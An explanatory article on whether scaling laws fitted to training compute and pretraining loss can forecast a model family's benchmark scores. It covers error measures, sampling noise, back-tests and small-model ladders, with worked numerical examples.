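# Whether scaling laws predict the benchmark scores of individual model families

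## Training compute, benchmark scores and model families

A scaling law for language models is a formula, fitted to the results of past training runs, that relates the computation used to train a model to how well it performs. The best-established scaling laws concern how well a model predicts text. People choosing between models usually look instead at benchmark scores, the share of questions a model gets right on a fixed test of a subject such as mathematics or programming. Researchers check whether scaling laws extend to these scores by fitting a curve to the results of some models and comparing it with the results of models left out of the fit.

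### How much computation a training run takes

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its parameters are its adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the long first phase of training, the model processes a very large body of text, and its parameters are gradually adjusted so that the tokens that actually come next get higher probabilities.

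Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted the arithmetic this takes. Write $N$ for the number of parameters and $D$ for the number of training tokens. Running the model forwards over one token costs about $2N$ operations, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to change the parameters costs about twice as much again, so each token costs about $6N$ operations and the whole run costs

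$$C \approx 6ND.$$

This is the model's training compute, in FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic). The count holds for dense models, in which every parameter is used to process every token.

The largest model in Delphi, a series that the Marin team trained to study scaling, has 24,963,098,112 parameters and was trained on 628,172,521,472 tokens, according to Marin's *About Delphi*. The approximation of six FLOP per parameter per token gives about 9.4 × 10²² FLOP. Marin reports 1 × 10²³, about 6% more. Most of the difference probably comes from operations that depend on how much text the model reads at once, which Kaplan and colleagues leave out of the approximation. By their expression, these operations add 4 to 5% for a network of Delphi's shape. Studies of scaling plot compute on a logarithmic axis, where each step is a factor of ten, so a gap of this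 size is barely visible.

The formula does not determine how a developer divides the compute between a larger network and more text. The largest Delphi model was trained on about 25 tokens per parameter, while a smaller model from Marin, with 6.7 billion parameters and 7 billion tokens, was trained on about one.

### Pretraining loss and its power law

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not train on. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, a probability of 0.9 gives about 0.11, and a probability of 1 gives zero. The pretraining loss is the average over many tokens.

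Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss falls as a power law in scale. If a developer divides the compute $C$ well between parameters and text, the loss is proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by about 0.89 from any starting point. Doubling the parameters alone, with plenty of text, multiplies it by 0.95. A power law is a straight line on log-log axes, which makes it easy to extend. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the upper end of their data, although they noted that the curve must flatten before loss reaches zero.

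Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put that flattening into the formula. They fitted more than 400 models with

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$E$ is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because the next word is not always predictable. The second term is the loss added by the network's finite size, and the third is the loss added by the finite amount of training. The fit also changed the recommended way to divide compute between model size and training text. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in equal proportion. Kaplan and colleagues had used one training schedule for runs of every length, which made the results of the short runs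 worse than they could have been.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tests its advice on how to divide compute between parameters and training tokens by comparing two large models with the same compute budget. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher. Training compute alone therefore does not determine a model's score, even when it is known exactly. Many developers also deliberately train a smaller model for longer than the optimum because it takes less compute to run.

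The power law for loss is an empirical pattern, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) reports that the reason for it remains unclear. The case for extrapolating beyond the data therefore rests on how well the law has held so far.

### What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark is a set of problems together with a rule for putting them to a model and a rule for grading the answers. Five benchmarks come up again and again in this field:

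- MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has four-choice questions in 57 subjects, from high-school biology to professional accounting.
- GSM8K has grade-school word problems in arithmetic, each with a single number as its answer.
- HumanEval has short programming tasks, which a model solves if its code passes the tests.
- AIME is an American mathematics competition for high-school students, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.
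- Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge, some multiple-choice and some free-form.

Two scores for the same model can differ for reasons unrelated to scale if they were produced under different scoring rules. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) graded GSM8K by reading the first number after a fixed marker in the response, and they counted a response without the marker as wrong. For Humanity's Last Exam, they had another language model judge the answers. Because models answer differently from one attempt to the next, they averaged each model's results over ten attempts at every AIME problem.

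Chance level is the score expected from guessing, which is 25% on a four-choice test. A model that has learned nothing about the subject will score close to that. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), a Chinchilla-family model with 1 billion parameters gets 25% on MMLU when the researchers score the letter of the answer and 27% when they score its text. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced the test, reports 34.5% for online workers without special training and estimates 89.8% for experts. On AIME, a blind guess is right about once in a thousand tries, so chance level is near zero.

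To compare tests with different chance levels, researchers often rescale the score $Q$:

$$Q' = \frac{Q - Q_{\text{chance}}}{1 - Q_{\text{chance}}}.$$

On a scale where guessing is 0 and a perfect score is 1, a score of 40% on a four-choice test becomes 0.2. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) estimated the chance level by averaging the scores of ten tiny models, each trained with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, instead of assuming it.

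### Why accuracy follows an S-curve

Loss can keep falling by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in compute, but accuracy has a floor at chance and a ceiling at 100%. Accuracy tends to stay flat, then climb, then level off when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, derive this shape from the power law in a few steps. Let $L$ now stand for the part of the loss above the floor $E$. A loss of $L$ per token corresponds to a probability of about $e^{-L}$ of producing the right token. If an answer needs $T$ right tokens in a row, and each is an independent draw, the chance of a fully right answer is $e^{-LT}$. Put in the power law $L = AC^{-\alpha}$ and the result is

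$$\text{accuracy} = e^{-ATC^{-\alpha}}.$$

An invented example shows the S-shaped curve. Suppose an answer takes ten tokens and the loss starts at 1 per token, which gives an accuracy of almost zero. As the loss halves six times, accuracy rises to 0.7%, 8%, 29%, 54%, 73% and then 86%. Each halving multiplies the compute required by the same factor (about 90, by Fogelson and colleagues' estimate from the Hoffmann results), so these scores fall at even intervals along the logarithmic compute axis. The loss shrinks by the same proportion at each step, while the gain in accuracy grows from less than one point to about 25 and then declines.

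The derivation is an idealisation because tokens in an answer are not independent, many answers can be worded in more than one acceptable way, and the curve for a multiple-choice test starts at chance rather than zero. A mix of easy and hard questions can also produce the same shape. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models a score as an S-shaped function of the gap between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty, with a steepness that depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty.

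Krajewski and colleagues found this shape on ARC-Easy (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the sensible continuation of a passage), where accuracy curved upwards at low compute and downwards at high compute. A plain power law for accuracy can bend in only one direction, so they fitted a power law to the logarithm of accuracy, which is equivalent to the formula above. In practice the ceiling may be somewhat below 100%, because popular benchmarks contain ambiguous or mislabelled questions.

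Below about 10²¹ FLOP, the Delphi models' accuracy stays near chance, even though the probabilities they give to the right answers improve smoothly. Forecasters therefore have almost no trend to extrapolate from these models' accuracies alone, which is one reason many researchers predict a loss first and then convert it to an accuracy.

### Two questions about a model family

A model family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained with nearly the same recipe, such as the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2. People who ask whether scaling laws predict a family's scores may want to know whether its small models predict its large ones, or whether the family lies on a trend fitted to other families.

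The difference is easiest to see in symbols. The logit of a score, $\ln\frac{Q}{1-Q}$, straightens an S-curve into a line. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, describe each family $f$ by a line of its own, which for accuracy reads

$$\operatorname{logit}(Q) \approx \alpha_f + \beta_f \log C.$$

A large model's score can be predicted from smaller models in its family only if $\alpha_f$ and $\beta_f$ stay constant as the models get larger. The family shares a trend with other families only if its values match theirs. Either condition can hold without the other, as a hypothetical example shows. The scores in the example all fall in the middle of the S-curve, which is roughly straight there.

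| Training compute (FLOP) | Trend of other families | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 40% | 52% | 43% |
| 10²³ | 50% | 62% | 48% |
| 10²⁴ | 60% | 72% | 61% |

Family A's score rises 10 points with every tenfold increase in training compute. Extending the line through its two smaller members predicts the largest member's score of 72% exactly. A forecast from the overall trend would have been 12 points too low for every member of the family, perhaps because its developer chose better training text.

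Family B's scores stay within 3 points of the trend, which predicts 60% for the largest model, against an actual score of 61%. Extending a line through the family's own small models gives a much worse forecast of 53%, 8 points too low, because their scores rise by only 5 points from one model to the next. Small deviations from the trend in opposite directions (3 points above, then 2 below) were enough to make that line too shallow.

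Any trend shared across families that depends on compute alone predicts the same MMLU score for Gopher and Chinchilla, so it must be wrong by at least 3.5 points for one of them. Predictions made within a single family have little data to work with, because open families usually come in only three to five sizes, as Ruan and colleagues note. The models in a family may also differ in more than size. Van Adrichem and colleagues studied five families, of which only Delphi was explicitly a ladder, a series built with one recipe for the purpose of prediction. They say they cannot tell how much of their forecasting error comes from the method and how much from irregularities in the other four families.

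Developers need to know whether scaling laws predict scores within a single model family before they commit to an expensive training run. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that it is usually feasible to train the largest models only once, so a developer has to choose the data and settings using small models and trust that those choices will work at full scale. Developers need to forecast task performance as well as loss, because lower loss does not reliably improve it. Safety teams want to know at what scale a dangerous ability will appear. A team inside the company can use the developer's own small models, but outsiders often have little more than a few released models of different sizes and the public scores of other families.

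For that purpose, an error in the predicted score is also an error in the predicted compute, and the error in compute can be far larger. The line through family B's two small models reaches 61% only at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly forty times the compute at which the family actually reaches that score.

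## Setting the standard a prediction must meet

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether benchmark scores are predictable, partly because they mean different things by "predictable". Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, studied 56,143 results from BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks. They trained a small neural network to predict each score from the model family, the number of parameters, the task and the number of worked examples in the prompt. The network explained more than 95% of the variance in results it had not seen, and they concluded that performance on BIG-bench follows predictable patterns. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, called scaling predictable on only 18 of 46 tasks.

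The two tests had little in common. Ye and colleagues hid results at random, so the network's training data usually included the same model's result on the same task with a different number of examples. When they hid every result of some families on some tasks, the explained variance fell to 86%, and they acknowledge that they mostly tested interpolation. Lourie and colleagues tested whether accuracy follows a straight line once the pretraining loss is suitably transformed. A developer cannot learn from either figure how many points a forecast for a larger model would have been off.

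### Four meanings of "predictable"

A curve that passes close to existing results is weak evidence that scores are predictable, though some researchers call them predictable on that basis. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, show why, using GSM8K's arithmetic problems and Pythia, an open family of eight models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. A formula that treats parameters and training tokens separately fitted the known results more tightly than a formula based on compute alone, but it was not significantly better at predicting the score of the model trained with the most compute.

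Two curves can fit the same results almost equally well and still disagree greatly when extrapolated. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) built an artificial set of training results and found two power laws for pretraining loss whose fits were both within 1% of the best possible. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, the two laws differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. On four real sets of results, the factor was between 14 and 146. Part of the disagreement on the real data comes from poor optimisation, because there the competing curves only had to match the fit that the usual procedure returns, which was 2% to 180% worse than the best available.

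Others mean that scores rise smoothly with scale, but a smooth rise can still be hard to extrapolate. In the invented S-curve of the previous section, accuracy went from 0.7% to 8% to 29%. Someone who knew only the first two scores and added the same gain again would have forecast about 15% for the third.

Many researchers look for a transformation, such as the logit, that turns the results into a straight line. This is too strict as a definition of "predictable". Lourie and colleagues class S-shaped tasks as irregular because S-curves are difficult to extrapolate, but a forecaster who fits an S-curve may still predict the scores closely. The definition is also too lenient, since results that follow a straight line may depart from it outside the observed range. Whether a task counts as predictable can depend on which models the researcher included. BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions, appeared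 to have no trend in one set of models that covered a narrow range of losses, but showed one in another set with a wider range.

A scaling-law prediction meets the standard only if its error is small on a larger model held out from the fit. The researcher fits a curve to smaller models, extrapolates it to the larger model's scale, and compares the predicted score with the actual one. Whether the error counts as small depends on several choices that the researcher has to report.

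### Units of error

If the prediction is 40% and the actual score is 42%, the absolute error is 2 percentage points and the relative error is 2/42, or 4.8%. If the prediction is 4% and the actual score is 6%, the absolute error is still 2 points, but the relative error is 33%. Relative error therefore makes forecasts for hard benchmarks, where scores are low, look worse than forecasts for easy ones. Absolute error makes them look better, because a forecast of 1% and an actual score of 3% differ by only 2 points. A reader who has the predicted and actual scores can compute both errors.

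Some studies measure error on a transformed scale, which makes it easy to misread. Schaeffer and colleagues report relative error in the negative logarithm of the pass rate, and for their compute formula it levelled off at about 10% when models had one or a hundred attempts per problem. For a model that solves 5% of problems, a 10% error on that scale means a forecast of 3.7% or 6.7%, and the higher forecast is about a third too high.

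An average error can also hide where a formula fails. *Skaling* (2026) compares formulas for pretraining loss on 112 expensive runs excluded from the fits. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula had an average error of about 2.3%, but 3.5% among runs with a near-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, which are the runs a developer following the usual advice would want to predict.

### Distance, number of models and baseline

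The extrapolation ratio is the target model's training compute divided by that of the largest model in the fit. It matters because an error in the curve's slope causes a larger forecast error as the ratio grows. If the slope is wrong by 2 points per tenfold increase in compute, that alone makes the forecast wrong by 2 points at a ratio of 10 and 4 points at a ratio of 100. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes the same growth for forecasts of loss, and notes that not knowing the exact floor of the curve adds to the uncertainty.

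Schaeffer and colleagues measured the effect directly by forecasting the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, trained with about 2.16 × 10²² FLOP, from fits to models under progressively lower compute caps. Forecasts from the compute formula were reliable up to a ratio of target compute to cap of about 100 for one or a hundred attempts per problem, and about 30 for ten thousand attempts. Beyond that, errors grew and the fitted parameters became unstable. An error is therefore uninformative without its ratio, because a 2-point error at a ratio of 3 may be a worse result than a 4-point error at a ratio of 100.

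The number of fitted models matters because a curve with three adjustable parameters can usually pass exactly through three points, so a perfect fit to three models is no evidence that the curve is right. Schaeffer and colleagues chose Pythia because families such as Llama 3 and Qwen 3 either have too few public checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) for the study's five-parameter formula or lack published figures for each model's training tokens. They used eight checkpoints for each Pythia size. Checkpoints from one run share a starting point and an order of training text, so several dozen checkpoints from eight runs provide less evidence than the same number of separate models.

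A forecast also needs a baseline to beat. The simplest baseline assumes that the target model will do no better than the best small model. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) tested baselines of this kind on forecasts of loss for many model families and found an average relative error of 18%. The best error they typically obtained from scaling laws was 4%, and they do not expect much better because repeated runs of the same design can differ by up to 3.5%. These figures apply only to loss, but forecasts of benchmark scores should also be compared with a baseline. On a task where scores barely change with scale, the no-change baseline will have a small error too, so matching it does not show that a scaling law is useful.

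A forecast for a single family has at least two baselines, the score of the family's best small model and the trend of other families. In the hypothetical family B of the previous section, repeating the best small model's score would have given a forecast 13 points too low. The line through the family's own small models beats that baseline but not the trend of other families, so it is the wrong method.

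### Checking a stated interval

Many forecasts are single numbers, so the reader must guess how large an error the forecaster considers normal. An interval makes this explicit. About nine in ten of a forecaster's 90% intervals should contain the outcome, and the share that do is called their coverage. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) checks coverage by counting how many true accuracies fall within the predicted range. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) reports 95% intervals for benchmark scores on two public leaderboards, and nearly all of them contain the observed score. Their width varies a lot between benchmarks, mostly because of real scatter among models, so more data would narrow them only a little. The target share is different for a fitted upper boundary, such as the one in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model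 Capabilities* (2026), because most scores should lie below it.

Coverage has to be read together with width, because an interval from 0% to 100% always contains the benchmark score. *Know When the Equation Is Wrong* (2026), a paper on fitting equations to data in general, uses the interval score, a standard measure that combines the two. Lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, the score is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside, both in percentage points. An interval from 40% to 50% scores 10 if the model gets 45%, and 10 + 20 × 2 = 50 if the model gets 52%. The interval from 0% to 100% always scores 100.

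Forecasters often compute intervals by refitting the curve to random resamples of the small models and recording how much the prediction varies. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) warns that these intervals are too narrow because they include uncertainty about the curve but not the scatter of new models around it. The paper instead bases the width on the formula's errors in predicting known runs that lie along the direction of extrapolation.

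Checking whether prediction intervals have their stated coverage takes many outcomes. Even if 90% intervals are exactly right, there is about a 13% chance that 16 or fewer out of 20 will contain the outcome. That calculation assumes the forecast errors are independent, but the errors on twenty benchmarks for one model are not, because a model that trained unusually well will tend to beat the forecast on most of them.

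### Sampling noise

Part of the gap between forecast and score comes from the benchmark's limited number of questions. Treat the $n$ questions as a random sample and let $p$ be the share of all such questions that the model would answer correctly. The standard error, the typical size of the chance deviation in the score, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

AIME is commonly scored on 30 problems. At a score of 50% with one attempt per problem, the standard error is √(0.25/30), or about 9 percentage points. MMLU has 14,042 test questions, and at a score of 70% the standard error is about 0.4 points. By the usual rule of two standard errors, chance can reasonably explain a miss of up to about 18 points on AIME, but only about 0.8 points on MMLU. A 5-point miss could therefore be chance on AIME, but it is strong evidence that an MMLU forecast was inexact. An MMLU forecast that is off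 by 1 point may still be good enough for choosing a training budget.

The small models' scores are noisy too, and extrapolation magnifies their noise. If a forecaster draws a line through two models a factor of ten apart in compute and extends it by another factor of ten, the forecast is twice the second score minus the first. When all three scores are near 50%, the standard error of the gap between forecast and outcome is √6 (about 2.4) times that of a single score. That is about 1 point on MMLU but about 22 points on AIME with a single attempt per problem, so AIME run that way can hardly test such a forecast.

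Averaging more attempts at each problem reduces some of this noise. If a model solves each of the 30 problems half the time, averaging ten attempts reduces the standard error from 9 points to 3. A model that always solves the same 15 problems and never the others gets the same score on every attempt, so there is no such noise to reduce. In both cases, the extra attempts don't measure how the model would do on next year's problems, so a claim about competition mathematics in general needs more problems. Schaeffer and colleagues took many samples per problem but used only 128 problems from each benchmark. For a model that solves 10% of such problems, the choice of problems alone gives a standard error of up to 2.7 points.

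### Which benchmarks give a usable signal

The formula above leaves out how much a model's score fluctuates between the last checkpoints of its training run, even when its ability has hardly changed. Adding questions to the benchmark doesn't remove this noise. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a range of 1.7 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, over the last 30 checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter models. The paper defines a benchmark's noise as the standard deviation of a model's scores over its final checkpoints, divided by the mean of those scores. It defines the benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of models trained with similar compute, divided by the group's mean score.

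The signal-to-noise ratio predicted fairly well (a correlation of 0.79) how often small models rank two training datasets in the same order as larger models do. For scaling laws, the relevant quantity was the target model's noise, which correlated at 0.65 across 30 tasks with the error in predicting a 13-billion-parameter model. Heineman and colleagues suggest treating this noise as a lower limit on the achievable error, so a forecast with a smaller error than that was lucky.

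The table gives some of their results. The ratios are for models with 1 billion parameters, and the errors are relative errors in predicting the 13-billion-parameter model from models of up to 1 billion. Bits per byte, a form of task loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Error, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Error, bits per byte |
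|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 27.9 | 2.5% | 61.8 | 0.5% |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 23.8 | 7.6% | 29.0 | 27.8% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 4.3% | 35.9 | 0.4% |
| HumanEval | 6.1 | 9.2% | 25.1 | 7.9% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 23.6% | 41.8 | 1.0% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 38.6% | 7.0 | 5.9% |

Scaling laws predict scores on knowledge tests well, but they predict mathematics and programming scores badly under the usual metrics. That ranking holds for small models, many of which can barely do the mathematics and programming tasks, and it may change at larger sizes. Switching to bits per byte reduced the prediction error on 73% of the benchmarks but increased it on SQuAD. The switch also changes what is being predicted, so a developer who has predicted the loss on GSM8K answers still does not know how many problems the model will solve.

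Removing questions, rather than adding them, can sometimes raise a test's ratio. The ratio for MMLU rose when Heineman and colleagues kept only the 16 of its 57 subjects with the highest ratios. Of the 20 subjects in which at least 5% of questions contain errors, half were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

### One task or an average of many

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) was an early paper that argued that loss on a broad range of text falls predictably with scale, while a specific ability can appear abruptly. It compared this to weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average. On three-digit addition, for example, GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters solved under 1% of problems, the 13-billion-parameter model solved 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model solved 80%.

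BIG-bench made it possible to look for this pattern across many tasks. Srivastava and colleagues, who introduced the collection in 2022, defined two measures, which Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, also use. Let $y_1, y_2, \dots$ be the scores of a family's models from smallest to largest, and let $I$ be the difference between the highest and the lowest score, with a minus sign if the highest belongs to a smaller model than the lowest. Then

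$$\text{linearity} = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\operatorname{mean}\,(y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}}, \qquad \text{breakthroughness} = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}\,(y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}}.$$

A single large jump inflates the mean of the squared steps between consecutive scores but hardly affects the median. On a hypothetical task with scores of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50%, linearity and breakthroughness both equal 4. If the scores are instead 10, 11, 12, 13 and 50%, linearity falls to about 2.2 and breakthroughness rises to 40.

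Quanta Magazine reports that performance improved smoothly with model size on most of the 204 tasks, while on others it stayed near zero and then jumped. Both measures describe existing results rather than forecasting error. One variant of arithmetic had high breakthroughness but was among the tasks that Ye and colleagues' network predicted best, probably because the network's training data included the same jump in other families or with other prompts. The measures can also vary for the same task. Zhao and colleagues trained small models on a counting task from hundreds of random starting points, and found one starting point that produced a steady rise and another that produced a sudden jump.

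*Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a forum post, reports a more pessimistic result for single tasks. It found no correlation between a BIG-bench task's gain from a small model to one with 7 billion parameters and its gain from that model to Gopher, which has 280 billion. This probably overstates how unpredictable single tasks are. The middle model's score is added in the first gain and subtracted in the second, so noise in that score pushes the correlation down. Also, a small gain can precede a large one even when a task's scores follow an S-curve exactly.

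Averaging helps because unrelated deviations cancel. If 200 tasks each deviate independently from their trends by about 10 points, their average deviates by about 10/√200, or 0.7 points. A 60-point jump on one task moves the average by only 0.3 points. Deviations that share a cause do not cancel. Heineman and colleagues had a relative error of 46% for the average of six mathematics tasks, compared with 39% for GSM8K alone and less than 1% for several individual knowledge tasks. A good forecast for an average is also little help in predicting any one ability in it, and a safety team may be worried about just one.

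### Back-tests and pre-registered forecasts

In a back-test, researchers hide some existing results and predict them from the rest. In a pre-registered forecast, they record the prediction before the result exists. Back-tests cost little, so researchers can repeat them for many targets and extrapolation ratios. A pre-registered forecast usually gives one test per expensive training run, but the forecaster cannot adjust it to fit the outcome.

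The difference matters because fitting a scaling law involves many choices, such as which curve shape to use, which small models to leave out and which benchmarks to report. Suppose each of ten curve shapes would miss a new model's score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 points. A researcher who picks one shape in advance has a median error of 3.4 points. If the researcher instead tries all ten on a known result and reports the closest, the median error is 0.4 points. The chosen shape is no better than the others, and its median error on the next model will again be 3.4 points. This example assumes the ten errors are independent. In practice, curves fitted to the same data tend to err in the same direction, so reporting the closest one usually understates the error by less.

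A back-test can remove much of this bias by selecting on one set of data and testing on another. To find a small set of BIG-bench tasks that could represent the whole collection, Ye and colleagues drew 5,000 random sets of each size, chose the best using one model family, and reported how well it did on a different family. A researcher can choose a curve shape in the same way, or at least publish the errors of every shape tried, as Schaeffer and colleagues did for their three formulas.

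A pre-registered prediction must specify the prompt, the grading rule, the number of attempts and how large an error would count as failure, as well as the predicted score.

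## Predicting a large model from small models trained the same way

Before an expensive training run, a developer can train a ladder of small models with the same recipe and extrapolate from their results. This gives a scaling law its best chance, because the models differ in little except scale. The procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the recipe that the target model will use.
2. Train small models at several scales with it.
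3. Choose the quantity to extrapolate, either accuracy itself or a loss that a second curve converts to accuracy.
4. Fit the curve or curves to the small models.
5. Record the prediction for the target model.
6. Train the target model and compare.

### Holding the recipe fixed

A recipe includes the network design, the mix of training text and the hyperparameters, which are settings the developer chooses before training. One of these, the learning rate, controls how far each update moves the model's parameters. Its best value depends on model size, so a fixed recipe usually means a fixed rule for choosing the settings at each model size.

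Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, used such a rule to derive the settings of their small models from those of a 7-billion-parameter target. The peak learning rate fell from 9.7 × 10⁻⁴ for the smallest model in the ladder to 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ for the largest. Their second target, with 13 billion parameters, broke this pattern with a learning rate of 9.0 × 10⁻⁴, three times that of the 7-billion-parameter target. A curve fitted to the ladder can't predict the effect of such a change.

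Developers also lower the learning rate during a run, and the loss falls as they do. The 7-billion-parameter target had stopped 3.9 trillion tokens into a 5-trillion-token schedule, so its learning rate was still too high for a fair comparison with ladder models that had completed their schedules. Bhagia and colleagues trained it on another 50 billion tokens while lowering the rate to 10% of its peak.

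*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these details matter for forecasts of pretraining loss. The forecast was fitted to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested on one with 268 million. Tuning the hyperparameters separately for each combination of model size and training length halved the squared error. Lowering the learning rate almost to zero before measuring the loss reduced the squared error by 98%.

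The amount of tuning mattered even more. With 4 or 16 randomly chosen settings at each size, the best losses showed no usable scaling law. With 64 settings the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models need this much searching because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If a developer tunes every size lightly, the smallest models will therefore tend to fall furthest short of their best loss. This makes the curve too steep and the forecast for the large model too optimistic.

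Such a search takes little compute at these sizes. If training tokens grow in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so one run at a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million. But models this small score at chance on many benchmarks, so they are more useful for forecasting loss than accuracy.

### Which small models to train, and how many

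Choshen and colleagues used 485 published models from more than 40 families. For each family, they held out the models with the most parameters, fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to the rest, and measured the error in the predicted pretraining loss. They consider five small models a safe number for making such a prediction.

Including larger models in the fit generally improved the forecast, because it then extrapolated less far, but the benefit was weak and uneven. In three families (GPT-3, Gopher and Meta's OPT), the four smallest models were enough to predict the largest to within 10%. In Pythia, the smallest models did not help, although a forecast for a model 34 times as large as any in the fit was still reliable.

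A single unusual model can distort the fit. Choshen and colleagues found that adding a larger model sometimes made the forecast worse, as with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Leaving out each small model in turn and predicting it from the others did not reveal which one was unusual. They therefore recommend using spare compute to train more sizes rather than to retrain the same size from different random starting points, because each new size provides information about both scale and chance variation.

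Lourie and colleagues leave open how to space the model sizes, but they expect a few widely separated sizes to be more informative than many close together. In one comparison they used only three sizes, with at least 128 runs at each. This is compatible with the guide's recommendation to use more models, because the families in the guide usually had one run per size, and extra models were the only way to average out the noise. A developer who has already reduced the noise at each size by tuning needs fewer sizes.

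Each run also produces checkpoints, and Choshen and colleagues predicted the final loss much better when they included them. Excluding checkpoints from the first 10 billion tokens, when loss is erratic, reduced the error for OPT and Pythia from more than 15% to between 4% and 10%. At an ordinary checkpoint the learning rate is still high, so the loss is worse than that of a complete run of the same length. Lourie and colleagues dealt with this by continuing from each checkpoint for 25% more steps while lowering the learning rate. This takes far less compute than a separate run for every length.

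The guide reports mixed results for two methods that need less compute than a ladder. The first is to train the target model for about 30% of its run and extrapolate the rest, but 30% of a very large run still takes a lot of compute. The second is to train a single small model and take the effect of model size from a scaling law fitted to another family. This method predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model in the open OLMo family to within 1%, using checkpoints from a 1-billion-parameter model. For the 175-billion-parameter OPT model, the error was 15% even when the forecast started from a 30-billion-parameter model.

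All these figures are for pretraining loss, and to forecast a benchmark score the developer still has to get from loss to accuracy.

### Two-step prediction

The first step predicts a loss from the number of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$. Bhagia and colleagues use the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues introduced for pretraining loss:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

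The second step converts that loss into accuracy with an S-curve:

$$\text{Acc}(L) = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(L - L_0)}} + b.$$

Here $b$ is the floor, which should be near chance level, and $a$ is the distance from the floor to the ceiling. $L_0$ is the loss at the midpoint of the curve. The steepness $k$ is negative because accuracy rises as loss falls. The first formula has five numbers to fit and the second has four, for a total of nine per benchmark.

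Small models that score near chance still help to fit the first curve, because their loss still falls with scale. Fitting the second curve requires only pairs of loss and accuracy, so every checkpoint from a model of any size can supply a point.

Predicting accuracy from loss works only if models with the same loss have the same accuracy. The evidence for this is fairly good when the training text stays the same. In Bhagia and colleagues' ladder, the checkpoints of all four model sizes lay close to a single S-curve for each task. Lourie and colleagues found one trend per task across models of different sizes, training lengths and network designs, although on some tasks the trend was irregular and accuracy did not always rise as loss fell. A developer who changes the training text has to refit the curve that relates loss to accuracy.

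An error in the predicted loss affects accuracy differently at different points on the curve. Take an invented four-choice test with a ceiling of 95%:

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.25 + \frac{0.70}{1 + e^{10(L - 0.75)}}.$$

Suppose the first step predicts a loss that is 0.03 too high.

| Actual loss | Actual accuracy | Predicted loss | Predicted accuracy | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 82.2% | 0.63 | 78.8% | 3.4 |
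| 0.75 | 60.0% | 0.78 | 54.8% | 5.2 |
| 1.00 | 30.3% | 1.03 | 29.0% | 1.3 |

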